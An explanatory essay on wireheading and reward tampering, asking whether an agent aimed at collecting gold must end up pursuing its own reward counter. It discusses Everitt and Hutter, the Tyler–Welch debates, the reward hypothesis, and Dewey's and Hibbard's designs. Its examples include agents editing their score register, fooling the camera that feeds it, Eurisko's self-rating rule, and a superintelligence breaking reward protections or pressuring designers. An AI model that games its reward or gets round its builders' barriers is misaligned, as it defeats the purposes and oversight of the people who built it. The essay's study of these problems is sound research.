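# Can an Agent Pursue an External Goal, Such as Collecting Gold, Without Pursuing Its Own Reward Counter?

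## An agent that collects gold and the counter that keeps score

In artificial intelligence and related philosophy, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a rat in a maze, that chooses actions according to what it predicts or has learned about their results. Some agents have an external goal, which depends on the state of the world outside the agent, such as how much gold it has collected. To pursue such a goal, the agent also needs an internal quantity that tracks how well it is doing or how well a plan would turn out. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, AI researchers and forum writers have argued over how the gold and the quantity relate. The quantity may be only a tool, like a grocer's scale. Or any agent clever enough to understand its own machinery may end up pursuing the quantity, and collect gold only while that is the easiest way to raise it.

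### Three plans for a robot

Suppose a robot's builders want gold. The robot digs up bars and carries them to a tray. A camera films the tray, and a recognition program counts the bars in the picture and writes the count into a register in the robot's memory. Before acting, the robot compares three plans. Plan A is to dig up gold. Plan B is to write a large number directly into the register. Plan C is to hold a picture of a thousand gold bars up to the camera, so that the program counts those bars and records the count as usual.

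| Plan | Gold bars collected | Bars the camera shows | Counter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: digging | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: editing the counter | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C: holding a picture of gold to the camera | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Plan B breaks the link between the camera and the counter, while Plan C breaks only the earlier link, between the tray and the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. Reward function tampering is interfering with the program that computes the score, or with its output, while input tampering is interfering with the information that the program receives. The paper also distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. If the builders intend one point per bar, the intended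 rewards for the three plans are 10, 0 and 0, and the observed rewards are 10, 1,000 and 1,000.

A reward signal is a number that measures how well a learning system has just done. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that relies on such signals, adjusts a system so that it collects more reward over time. The reward counter is the physical register that holds the reward or score. In the robot, it is the piece of memory that Plan B overwrites.

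A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, history or world, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. It is not a signal or a place in memory, and it can rate a world that never comes about. Everitt and Hutter (2016) use this distinction in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, where they propose an agent that learns a utility function from its reward signal instead of maximising the signal itself, as the usual agent does.

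To apply a utility function to plans, the agent needs a world model, an internal description of how the world is and how it responds to actions. The standard way to combine the two is to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability:

expected utility of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the plan) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose the robot is less sure of its digging than the table implies. Its world model gives Plan A an 80 per cent chance of ten bars and a 20 per cent chance of none, and its utility function counts bars. Plan A then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. This score is also a number inside the robot, so it is easy to confuse with the counter, but the counter records what has happened so far, while the score rates something that has not happened yet. Much of the later argument depends on whether an agent that picks the plan with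 the highest score thereby wants the score. Mathematically, the formula works equally well whether utility is the number of bars in the tray, the number of bars in the camera's picture, or the figure in the register.

Wireheading means raising a reward or score directly instead of bringing about what its designers meant it to measure. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current into their own brains. Researchers still apply the term to trained systems, for instance in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), but they define it differently. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, count it as a special case of reward hacking that interferes with the measurement itself, whereas reward hacking in general exploits a score that captures the designers' purpose badly. Yet one of their examples of ordinary reward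 hacking is very close to Plan C: a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that the object looked grasped. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, writes that an agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the rat's wire. In the broad sense of the word, both Plan B and Plan C are wireheading.

### When the counter is only an implementation detail

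Engineers call a part of a system an implementation detail when it doesn't matter how that part is made. More precisely, a part of an agent is an implementation detail if it could be replaced with another that has the same function without changing what the agent aims at. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's electronic register with a mechanical tally wheel and rewires the robot so that everything that read the register now reads the wheel. If the robot aimed at gold before and still does, the register was an implementation detail. If it aimed at a high number in that particular register, the register was part of its goal, and the engineer has removed it.

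This test has a loophole, because a robot might aim for a high figure in whatever device serves as its counter. That aim would survive the swap, since the tally wheel is now the counter, but we wouldn't call the counter a mere detail of such a robot. So the test needs a second condition, which is that the whole aim can be stated without mentioning the counter. "As many bars in the tray as possible" meets this condition, but "as high a score as possible" doesn't, because the score is whatever the counter shows.

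A robot can pass for either of two reasons. Its world model may contain the pit, the bars and the tray but not the counter's memory register, so it never considers editing the register as an alternative to digging. Or it may represent the counter but not value it. It can then predict that Plan B would bring the figure to 1,000, but its utility function gives that figure no weight.

Tomasik (2014) makes nearly the same distinction in an essay on whether animals and AI systems wirehead. He argues that agents with world models should generally avoid wireheading, either because they cannot work out how to do it or because they can but see that it would set back what they currently value. His conclusion is tentative, and he mentions hearing of real AI systems that did wirehead.

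Ignorance of the counter is a weaker protection than indifference to it. Ignorance lasts only until the robot learns how its own circuits work, and even an ignorant robot can stumble on the equivalent of a drug. Tomasik's example is a light-seeking robot that ends up pressing against a lightbulb for ever. Indifference would not wear off as the robot learned more about itself, but the sceptics deny that a machine can be indifferent to its counter. Watching the robot does little to settle the matter, because one that digs all day may be ignorant of its counter, indifferent to it, or interested only in the counter but yet to find a way to reach it.

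### Where the dispute took shape

The gold example comes from a comment thread. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, addressed a different worry. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and that designers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky replied that any finite set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts, including some under which a microscopic smiley face counts as a smile.

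Tim Tyler, an essayist on machine intelligence, commented underneath that companies were more likely to build machines that maximise the companies' own worth, and that dollars at least gave a fairly unambiguous measure. Someone replied with a link to an article on hyperinflation. Tyler then switched from dollars to wealth measured in gold, silver or barrels of oil. His opponent imagined a machine that founds an oil bank and issues vouchers, each nominally good for one barrel, for vastly more oil than it holds. Tyler objected that the vouchers would be worthless and that the machine would know it. He called the contrary view an economic version of the "wirehead fallacy". The opponent replied that the machine was not wireheading, because it never touched a reward counter. It was satisfying the utility function it had, the opponent argued, and the problem was that its designers had written the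 wrong one.

Tyler's answer framed the question the way it is still framed. He wrote that the aim is to maximise actual access to resources in the world, "and not merely the value of some internal register symbolically representing that". He suggested measuring this access by the number of grams of gold one could buy, a measure that need not be precise to be useful.

That thread mixes a disagreement about whether a machine can care about wealth and not about a register with another about how to define wealth. Tyler's reply addresses only the first, and purchasing power is hard to define. The opponent had already pointed out that people value the gold in Fort Knox at the market price per ounce, although selling all of it would make the price fall sharply. A robot that counts bars in a tray avoids this difficulty because its goal doesn't depend on prices, which leaves only the question about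 the register.

*The Wirehead Problem*, an undated essay by Tyler, gives a cleaner case that involves no economics. Someone wants a superintelligent machine to find as many prime numbers as possible, and writes a utility function that refers to a counter of the primes found so far. The machine may notice that it can raise the counter without testing any numbers. By the replacement test, this is hardly surprising. The designer made the counter part of the goal rather than an implementation detail, so a machine that changes the counter directly is doing what its utility function specifies.

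Tyler concludes from such cases that a machine that can rewrite itself must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and that those goals must accurately represent the state its designers want. He thinks most of the difficulty is in the second requirement. A machine told to cool the planet by minimising thermometer readings could dip the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, which is the same strategy as Plan C. He also concedes that nobody has rigorously proved that real self-modifying systems would keep their goals stable.

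By 2012 people had used the word "wireheading" in so many ways that Anja Heinisch tried to define it on the forum LessWrong. On her account, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. An agent wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps. If the robot's true utility is the number of bars in the tray, Plan C opens a gap of 1,000, because the tray is empty but the picture from which the robot forms its view of the world shows a thousand bars.

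Readers quickly asked what makes a utility function the "true" one. For a machine, one can point to the designers' intentions, but an animal has no designer, and a person with implanted electrodes might sincerely say he had wanted the stimulation all along. Even for a machine, the answer is open to doubt, since Yudkowsky observed in the discussion that an AI that seizes its own reward behaves just as its programmers defined it, but not as they had hoped.

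Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, found Heinisch's definition too general because it covers nearly every case in which an agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the real objective. On his own definition, an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal and no longer does so afterwards. He imagines an AI tasked with raising air pressure. The AI wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter or builds small pressurised domes around the world's barometers. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it would not be wireheading, because the AI would be changing the thing measured on the same scale as the goal. Armstrong accepts that his definition gives no sharp answer when the domes grow and merge.

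Armstrong's version copes better with scale, but it still has the problem about true utility. He acknowledges that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a machine that seizes the score has done nothing wrong if its designers really wanted a high score. Calling Plan B wireheading therefore judges the robot by its builders' purpose, and a definition cannot settle what the robot itself is pursuing. In a survey accepted for publication in 2013, Yampolskiy judged wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving machines to be an unsolved problem, though he noted that many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead.

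There are four main positions on this question. Curt Welch, replying to Tyler's newsgroup post *Learning What to Value* (2011), argued that any machine that maximises an expected value must contain hardware that computes that value, so every such agent ultimately maximises its own internal measure. The second position is that a goal can be about the world itself. The agent compares possible futures by the gold in them, and the number it computes is a means of comparing them. The third is that goals are a kind of belief, so an agent acts to make the world match what it expects and has no separate utility to maximise. The fourth is that reward during training shapes what an agent does, but that does not make reward what the agent wants.

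## The view that every agent maximises its own internal measure

Tyler (2009), in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, saw no logical reason why a machine that learns from rewards must come to treat reward as its goal. Welch replied in the same newsgroup thread by asking how a gold-seeking robot decides whether to turn left or right. Welch argued that the robot has to estimate how much gold each turn would bring and compare the estimates. Because these estimates, rather than the gold itself, directly determine which way the robot turns, Welch concluded that its real goal is to raise them.

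### Welch's argument in five steps

Welch made the case again in Tyler's 2011 thread about a paper by Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher who had contrasted agents that maximise reward with agents that maximise a utility function. The posts in the two threads add up to this argument:

1. Any machine that chooses between actions must contain hardware that computes a measure of how good each action is likely to be.
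2. One can therefore see the machine as two machines, one that computes the measure and one that picks actions to maximise the output of that computation.
3. A high value of the measure is therefore the machine's real goal, and gold is only a means to it.
4. It makes no difference whether designers call the measure "reward" or "utility", or whether they count the hardware that computes it as part of the agent or part of its environment.
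5. An agent that is able to alter the measure, and able to learn that altering it would raise it, will therefore do so.

The fourth step challenges the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, which puts the agent and the environment in separate boxes and has the reward arrive from the environment. A utility function is normally drawn inside the agent's box. Welch argued that a circuit is a physical object whichever box it is in, so a capable agent may find a way to change it. Tyler largely accepted this. The one difference he saw was that builders can write the goal directly into an evaluator inside the agent, whereas an agent that only receives rewards has to work out the goal for itself.

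Welch used the example of a robot that seeks darkness to argue that an agent's real goal is internal. Its builders have to give it light sensors, and it learns whatever behaviour lowers their output. In Welch's view, if the robot finds a way to lower the output while sitting in direct sunlight, it has achieved its true goal. This is convincing for a machine so simple that nothing in it distinguishes a dark room from a covered sensor, but less so for a robot whose world model represents the room and the sensor separately. That robot still acts on internal representations, but they need not be its goal, just as a driver relies on her beliefs about the road when her goal is to reach a town.

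Welch expected a gold-seeking robot that studied its own circuits to discover that its choices had always followed an internal signal and not the yellow metal. It would then take "gold" to mean that signal, and go on collecting "gold" by raising the signal.

Welch also held that the measure must be a single number. If raising an arm gains one unit of reward X and loses one unit of reward Y, and keeping it still does the reverse, he argued, the machine cannot choose without a formula for converting X into Y. Tyler objected that animals have several reward signals, some of which act through spinal reflexes without reaching the brain. Welch replied that separate signals could control separate muscles, but that it was logically impossible for two signals to control one decision unless something first combined them.

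### Barriers and ignorance

On this view, a capable machine will manipulate its reward counter unless it is physically unable to reach it or does not know that doing so would increase its reward. A reader's comment under Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* makes the same claim about every artificial general intelligence, and adds that designers can manage the problem by controlling those two conditions.

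Welch suggested several barriers himself. Builders could surround the processor with pain sensors, make the memory erase itself when anyone tampers with it, or run the AI in a simulated world with no connection to the outside. He doubted that pain would stop a machine that understood its own design, since it could build a second machine to perform the operation. By 2011 he was describing an arms race between intelligence and the barriers, which might limit how intelligent agents can become. He had also suggested such a limit as a possible reason why we see no advanced alien civilisations.

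He conceded that the robot will go on collecting real gold if that is its only way to raise the measure. His view therefore allows gold-collecting robots to be useful, but implies that they would stop digging if an easier way to raise the measure became available and they knew about it.

Tomasik described an agent that could wirehead but declines to. On Welch's account, such an agent would be impossible, because what an agent values is its own internal measure.

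In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed barriers and was pessimistic about most of them. He expected that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would work for early systems and those below human level, but that a superintelligent system might break the protection, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on its designers. Both of his examples from real machines come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. One of its rules earned a very high rating just by looking for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Lenat put up a barrier by separating the code that evaluated rules from the code that Eurisko could change.

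Eurisko shows that selecting for a high rating can favour whatever raises the rating. This is a weaker claim than Welch's fifth step, because Eurisko did not spread the rule by understanding its rating system and deciding to exploit it.

Yampolskiy called wireheading unsolved because he had two main doubts about the common view that capable machines would choose not to do it. One was that they would make mistakes. Even if a machine judged changes to itself with 99 per cent accuracy, he argued, it would make a wrong decision almost at once, because it makes trillions of decisions a second. But this calculation treats all those decisions as decisions about self-modification, and damaging a goal by mistake is not evidence that the agent was pursuing a high counter.

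The other doubt, which is closer to Welch's view, is that an agent that fully understood its design might conclude that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. Yampolskiy raises this only as a possibility, so his survey supports calling the problem open, but not the conclusion that every capable optimiser will wirehead.

### The reward hypothesis

The formal idea closest to Welch's view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposes that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, expressed as a single number.

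In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a goal can be expressed in terms of reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since actions have uncertain results, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. A goal can be "well thought of" in terms of reward if some reward function ranks every way of behaving in the same order as the preferences do. They proved that such a function exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

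| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
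| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function over histories, and one could define the reward for each step as the rise in utility that it brings. That reward might depend on everything that had happened before, however. The fifth condition ensures that a Markov reward will do, which means one that depends only on the agent's latest experience. Utility then has a simple form:

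utility of a history = reward for its first step + discount × utility of the remaining steps

Suppose the robot gets 1 for a bar and 0 for an empty hole, and the discount is 0.9. A history in which it finds a bar, then nothing, then another bar is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.81.

Bowling and colleagues also extend the result to a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it rewards. The preferences in that case are the designer's, so the theorem covers which preferences the designer can express as rewards and does not establish what the agent wants.

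### Goals that no single reward can express

Some simple tasks fail the conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives one with two states and two actions, in which the designer accepts any behaviour that uses a different action in each state. For example, the robot might pass through two rooms and light either a red or a green lamp in each. Its builders want one lamp of each colour, in either order.

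Let the reward in the first room be *a* for red and *b* for green, and in the second room *c* for red and *d* for green. The totals are:

| Lamps lit | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Green, then red | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| Red, then red | No | *a* + *c* |
| Green, then green | No | *b* + *d* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The builders therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable behaviours score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second room's reward does not help, because it changes both sums by the same amount.

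Such tasks are not rare. For example, no Markov reward can express the instruction to keep moving in one direction on a grid when any direction will do. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Their algorithms efficiently find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

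An easy fix for the lamp task is to include the colour of the first lamp in the robot's state, so that the reward in the second room can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition. It is therefore a limit on what a reward without memory can express, and Welch could accept that limit without giving up anything important.

Other failures bear more directly on his claim that every decision needs a single measure. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made of several numbers can characterise any set of acceptable behaviours that involve no randomness. Part of the limit therefore comes from using only one number.

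An agent with a constrained goal can use two measures, one to maximise and one to keep within a limit. Suppose a robot's builders want as many gold bars as possible, but will accept an average loss of no more than half a drill per trip. A careful plan brings 4 bars and loses no drills, while a reckless plan brings 10 bars and loses one. The careful plan is better because the reckless one breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before either plan and stays at home if it lands tails. The careful plan then brings 2 bars on average, while the reckless plan brings 5 and loses half a drill, which is within the limit, so the reckless plan is better. Adding the same chance of staying at home to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract case of this kind to show that constrained goals can violate independence.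 No reward that the robot maximises on average can reproduce both preferences.

Yet the robot can choose without deciding how many bars of gold a drill is worth. It discards the plans that lose too many drills and takes whichever remaining plan brings the most gold. Welch could reply that this rule still ranks the plans, and that each rank can be given a number. But such a number would only record the robot's choice, and would not be the common currency that he said the choice required.

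*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) urges the field to stop concentrating on environments at the expense of agents, and to stop treating learning as a search for a solution after which learning ends. It considers the reward hypothesis barely a dogma and proposes a more "nuanced" treatment of it. The completeness axiom rules out goals that involve incomparable values, such as happiness and justice, and the independence axiom rules out some attitudes to risk. The paper advises researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals.

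Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept Bowling's theorem but argue that living agents fail two of its conditions. Completeness fails, they say, because evolution produces organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single ordering can rank. This is their weaker argument, since completeness concerns the preferences of the agent that holds the goal, and no organism has to choose which species to be. They cite theories on which a similar selection process occurs inside a brain during one lifetime, but the argument then depends on those theories.

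Hamidi and Deacon make a better case against independence. An animal's body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so keeping them in range is more like the limit on lost drills than like a quantity to maximise. They grant that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can merge the drives into one number. A constraint is harder to merge. Under a constraint, the only best policy may be a random one, whereas a single reward always allows a best policy without randomness. In the drill example, tossing a coin to choose between the careful and reckless plans brings 7 bars and loses half a drill on average, which is better than either non-random plan that respects the limit.

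### Maximising a number and wanting it

Even if an agent's preferences meet all five conditions, it does not follow that the agent wants the reward number itself. The theorem starts with the preferences, and Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the reward from them. One robot might rank histories by the gold it collects and another by the figure in its register, and both rankings can meet the conditions. Both robots then maximise a number in the theorem's sense, although one digs for gold and the other edits its register. Because the theorem applies equally to both, it cannot show that the first robot really wants a higher figure in its register.

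The same point applies to the size of the rewards, which the theorem fixes only up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore leaves the robot's preferences unchanged, but it would matter a great deal to a robot that wanted a high number in its register.

Any machine that follows a fixed policy can also be described as maximising reward. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy chooses in each situation and 0 to every other action, the machine maximises reward by construction. This description fits even a thermostat, and we learn nothing from it about what goes on inside one. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a language in which a designer conveys a task to a learner, and they assume from the start that the learner maximises reward. They leave for future work whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

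Welch's opponents therefore reject his third step, from a machine that picks the highest-scoring action to a machine whose goal is a high score. His phrase about picking actions "to maximize the output" fits two different designs. One planner predicts what its measuring part will read after each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reading. That planner aims at the measure, so Welch's conclusion follows for it. Another planner uses its measuring part to compare possible futures and chooses the one that scores best, which is how Dewey described his own agents when he replied to Welch. This planner needs the measure to choose, but it does not aim for a high future reading.

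Tyler had objected to the same step in 2009, writing that Welch was assuming what was in doubt. He agreed that a gold-collecting robot would have a counter, but he thought the robot could treat it as an implementation detail and replace it if it interfered with collecting gold. His example was a self-improving version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which rated positions with a function of about 8,000 components. Such a machine would rewrite the function to play better chess. If its goal were high ratings, it would instead make the function rate every position highly. Welch could reply that the machine's real goal is whatever it uses internally to measure "better chess", but this would again assume that an agent's internal measure is its goal.

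Welch's remaining defence was to equate intelligence with reinforcement learning. He thought it a contradiction to call a machine intelligent if it did not maximise a single reward signal. Tyler had proposed building the robot to be completely certain that its purpose was to collect gold. Welch objected that intelligence is the power to change in response to experience, so a machine with fixed beliefs would be less intelligent. Tyler answered that only the ultimate goal has to stay fixed, while everything the machine values as a means can change. That answers the objection about learning, but Tyler's proposal has another weakness, because a robot could be certain of what its builders made it for and still care about something else. Welch believed that an intelligent gold-seeker with no higher goal of reward was impossible, but wrote that only working AI hardware could show which of them was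 right.

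## The view that a goal can be about the world itself

A single coherent design on paper would count against Welch's claim of impossibility, even without working hardware. Around 2011, Dewey, Hibbard and a LessWrong user called cousin_it each described one.

### Dewey's two decision rules

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. With the notation slightly simplified, a reward maximiser picks the action *a* for which this sum is highest:

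value of *a* = Σ P(*H* | *h*, *a*) × (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ)

Here *h* is the history, all the agent's actions and observations so far. *H* is a complete history that starts with *h*, continues with action *a* and ends at the last step, *m*. P(*H* | *h*, *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *H* if it takes *a* now. The rewards run from *r*ₖ, at the present step *k*, to *r*ₘ, at the last step. Σ means that the agent does this multiplication for every possible *H* and adds the results.

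Dewey's alternative is the observation-utility maximiser:

value of *a* = Σ P(*H* | *h*, *a*) × *U*(*H*)

Only the last factor has changed. *U* is a utility function over complete histories. The designers write it into the agent, so the agent doesn't need anyone to send it a score.

For the gold robot the change makes a difference at once. If its reward is the figure in the register, the first rule gives 10 to digging and 1,000 to editing the counter. If *U* instead counts the bars that the camera shows at the end, the second rule still gives 10 to digging but 0 to editing the counter. (Holding up a picture of gold would still score 1,000, because this *U* sees the tray only through the camera.)

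Welch had objected that an observation-utility maximiser is a reward maximiser too, because some piece of hardware must compute the expected value. Dewey replied on LessWrong that such an agent acts to bring about universes that score highly according to *U*, not universes to which it will later assign a high utility. It applies its current utility function to every future it considers, whereas a reward maximiser has to predict what reward its rewarder will give and may try to influence it.

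One can write down the agent that Welch had in mind by putting a different function in the last place:

value of *a* = Σ P(*H* | *h*, *a*) × *U*ᴴ(*H*)

*U*ᴴ stands for whatever utility function the agent's hardware would be running at the end of history *H*. Suppose the robot considers a plan to rewire its evaluator to give every history a million, then sit beside an empty tray. This third rule scores the plan at a million, while Dewey's rule scores it at 0 because the robot's current function counts bars and the camera would show none. Welch was right that the evaluator is a physical object that a clever robot could alter. But the robot has to score the alteration before choosing it, using the evaluator it has not yet altered.

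Hibbard put a mathematical version of Welch's objection to Dewey. If every reward is zero except the last, and the last equals the utility of the whole history, the two rules pick the same actions, so every observation-utility maximiser would seem to be a reward maximiser. Dewey replied that in this framework a reward arrives from the environment as part of an observation, so nobody can make it equal to a formula by definition. This seems right, because a real reward channel could deliver the value of *U*(*H*) for years and then break, or the agent could break it, and the two rules would then recommend different actions.

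Dewey proved that one can write any agent as an observation-utility maximiser, given a suitable *U*, so knowing only that a machine is one doesn't tell us how it will behave. A robot whose *U* counts the figure in the register would edit the register. Dewey allowed for this when he wrote that his agent was unlikely to alter its utility function unless that function directly valued such alterations. His rule therefore refutes the claim that every maximiser pursues its own measure, but designers must still find a *U* that is about gold.

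Tyler did not share Welch's view that all such systems wirehead, but he thought that systems like Dewey's were likely to do so unless their builders took special care. In the LessWrong discussion, he asked how to tell a machine to maximise temperature itself rather than some proxy or perception of temperature.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with the example of his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged that they were reasonably happy, and their happiness was one of his motives. He applied this motive to his mental model of the house, which he had built from past observations, and not to what he could see or hear at the time. A film on television would not change his judgement, because he would know it was make-believe and would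 not use it to update his model of the real world.

He proposed building agents that compute utility in the same way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from that model.

For the first step, Hibbard treats each possible model as a computer program *q* that may include random choices. The agent selects the program with the highest value of

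P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would have produced the observations in history *h*, given the agent's actions. In Hibbard's example, a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(*h* | *q*) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor, ρ(*q*), is the program's probability before any evidence. It halves with each extra bit of the program's length, so simpler models start out more probable.

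Suppose the gold robot once held a picture of gold up to its camera, saw a thousand bars, put the picture down and saw an empty tray. In one program, the camera always shows the tray. The thousand bars are then a freak event, so this program assigns the history a probability of 0.01. A second program adds the rule that a picture held in front of the lens hides the tray, and assigns the history a probability of 0.9. If the added rule makes the second program three bits longer, its starting probability is one eighth of the first program's. Counting the first program's starting probability as 1, the scores are 0.01 and 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125, so the robot adopts the second program. To tell the two apart, the robot needed the record of its own actions as well as its observations, which is why Hibbard insists that a model-based utility function depends on both.

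In the second step the agent works out what the model implies about things it cannot observe directly:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

*q* is now the chosen program, and *z* is one possible sequence of its internal states, such as whether there was a bar in the tray at each moment. P(*z* | *h*, *q*) is the probability of that sequence given the history, and *u*_q assigns a number to the history and the sequence together. Suppose the robot drops a heavy lump into the tray just as steam covers the camera. If the lump has a 90 per cent chance of being gold according to the model, and a bar in the tray is worth 1, the utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, even though the robot can't see the lump. Holding up the picture has a utility of 0, because the tray in the model stays empty however many bars the camera shows.

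Everitt and Hutter later gave compact definitions that make the difference easier to see. Their reward agent adds up, over all states *s* and rewards *r*, the probability of the state times the probability of the reward in that state times *r*. Their utility agent adds up the probability of each state times *u*(*s*). The second sum doesn't include the reward, so the utility agent gains nothing by interfering with it. They compare the two agents to people offered a machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which would supply the most pleasant delusions for life. The reward agent would plug itself in, and the utility agent would refuse.

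### The price of a goal in the model

Hibbard supports his proposal with two simple example environments, but acknowledges that they are not a proof for any broad class of agents. He also acknowledges a more basic difficulty, which is that an agent needs a utility function from its first step, before it has learned the model the function is supposed to apply to.

How serious this problem is depends on how much the designers know about the environment. In chess they know it completely, so they can program the model in advance and define utility on it directly. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard says, they cannot define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world lies in between. Designers know that it contains people, buildings, debts and crops, but it is too complex and changeable to program in advance. They must therefore write specifications, which the agent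 later matches to structures in the model it has learned. The specifications can take almost any form, including text, images, sounds and tables of numbers. For the gold robot, they might include photographs of gold bars and the metal's density and melting point.

The agent also needs a reason to learn the model. Hibbard gives it a temporary training utility function that rewards learning about the environment, and has it switch to the mature function once its predictions are accurate enough. If no structure in the learned model matches the specifications, the agent either fails or keeps searching. The method therefore depends on prior assumptions about the world. Hibbard accepts that it will not work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents that humans design for our own.

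In his 2013 note, Hibbard agreed that the method needs an accurate model, but he thought that agents with inaccurate models would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. He wrote that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer about models that are wrong in general, but it is less reassuring about a model that predicts everything well while representing the world in a form its designers can't read. Everitt and Hutter point out that when an agent's representation of the world is opaque, as in a neural network, writing a good utility function over it by hand may be very hard. A reward agent avoids this problem because its designers only have to reward it according to how satisfied they are.

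### A paperclip-maker in the Game of Life

Chess is an easy case partly because the chess computer is not on the board. Welch had stressed that a real machine is part of its environment and can reach its own circuits. The third design addresses this point by putting the machine inside the world it acts on.

That world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. There are no players, and the starting pattern determines everything that happens. Four live cells in a square, called a block, never change. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and patterns called guns fire gliders one after another. With enough of these parts, one can build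 a working computer made of the same cells as everything around it.

In *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, cousin_it imagined running an AI program on such a computer. The program contains a formal description of the whole grid, including the computer and the program itself, which is possible through a trick called quining. It searches for proofs that if a certain number appears in its output register, the grid will end up in a certain state, rather than simulating the grid step by step. When it finds such a number, it writes the number in the register and halts. The register controls a pair of glider guns, which turn the number into events on the grid.

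To make the program a paperclip-maker, cousin_it let blocks stand for paperclips. If the universe is finite, the program searches for an output that leads to a stable grid with as many blocks as possible.

His first, stranger example was a program that looks for an output that would leave the universe empty. If it finds one, the computer destroys everything, including itself. This case is awkward for Welch because no register is left to hold a high score once the program has achieved its goal.

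In April 2012 cousin_it brought up the paperclip-maker in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong thread about Nick Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent machine could have almost any motivation. He was replying to Dmytry, who held that practical AI systems have goals defined on internal representations. Dmytry argued that wireheading is therefore a perfectly good way to achieve the goal, and that only constraints imposed by the designers prevent it.

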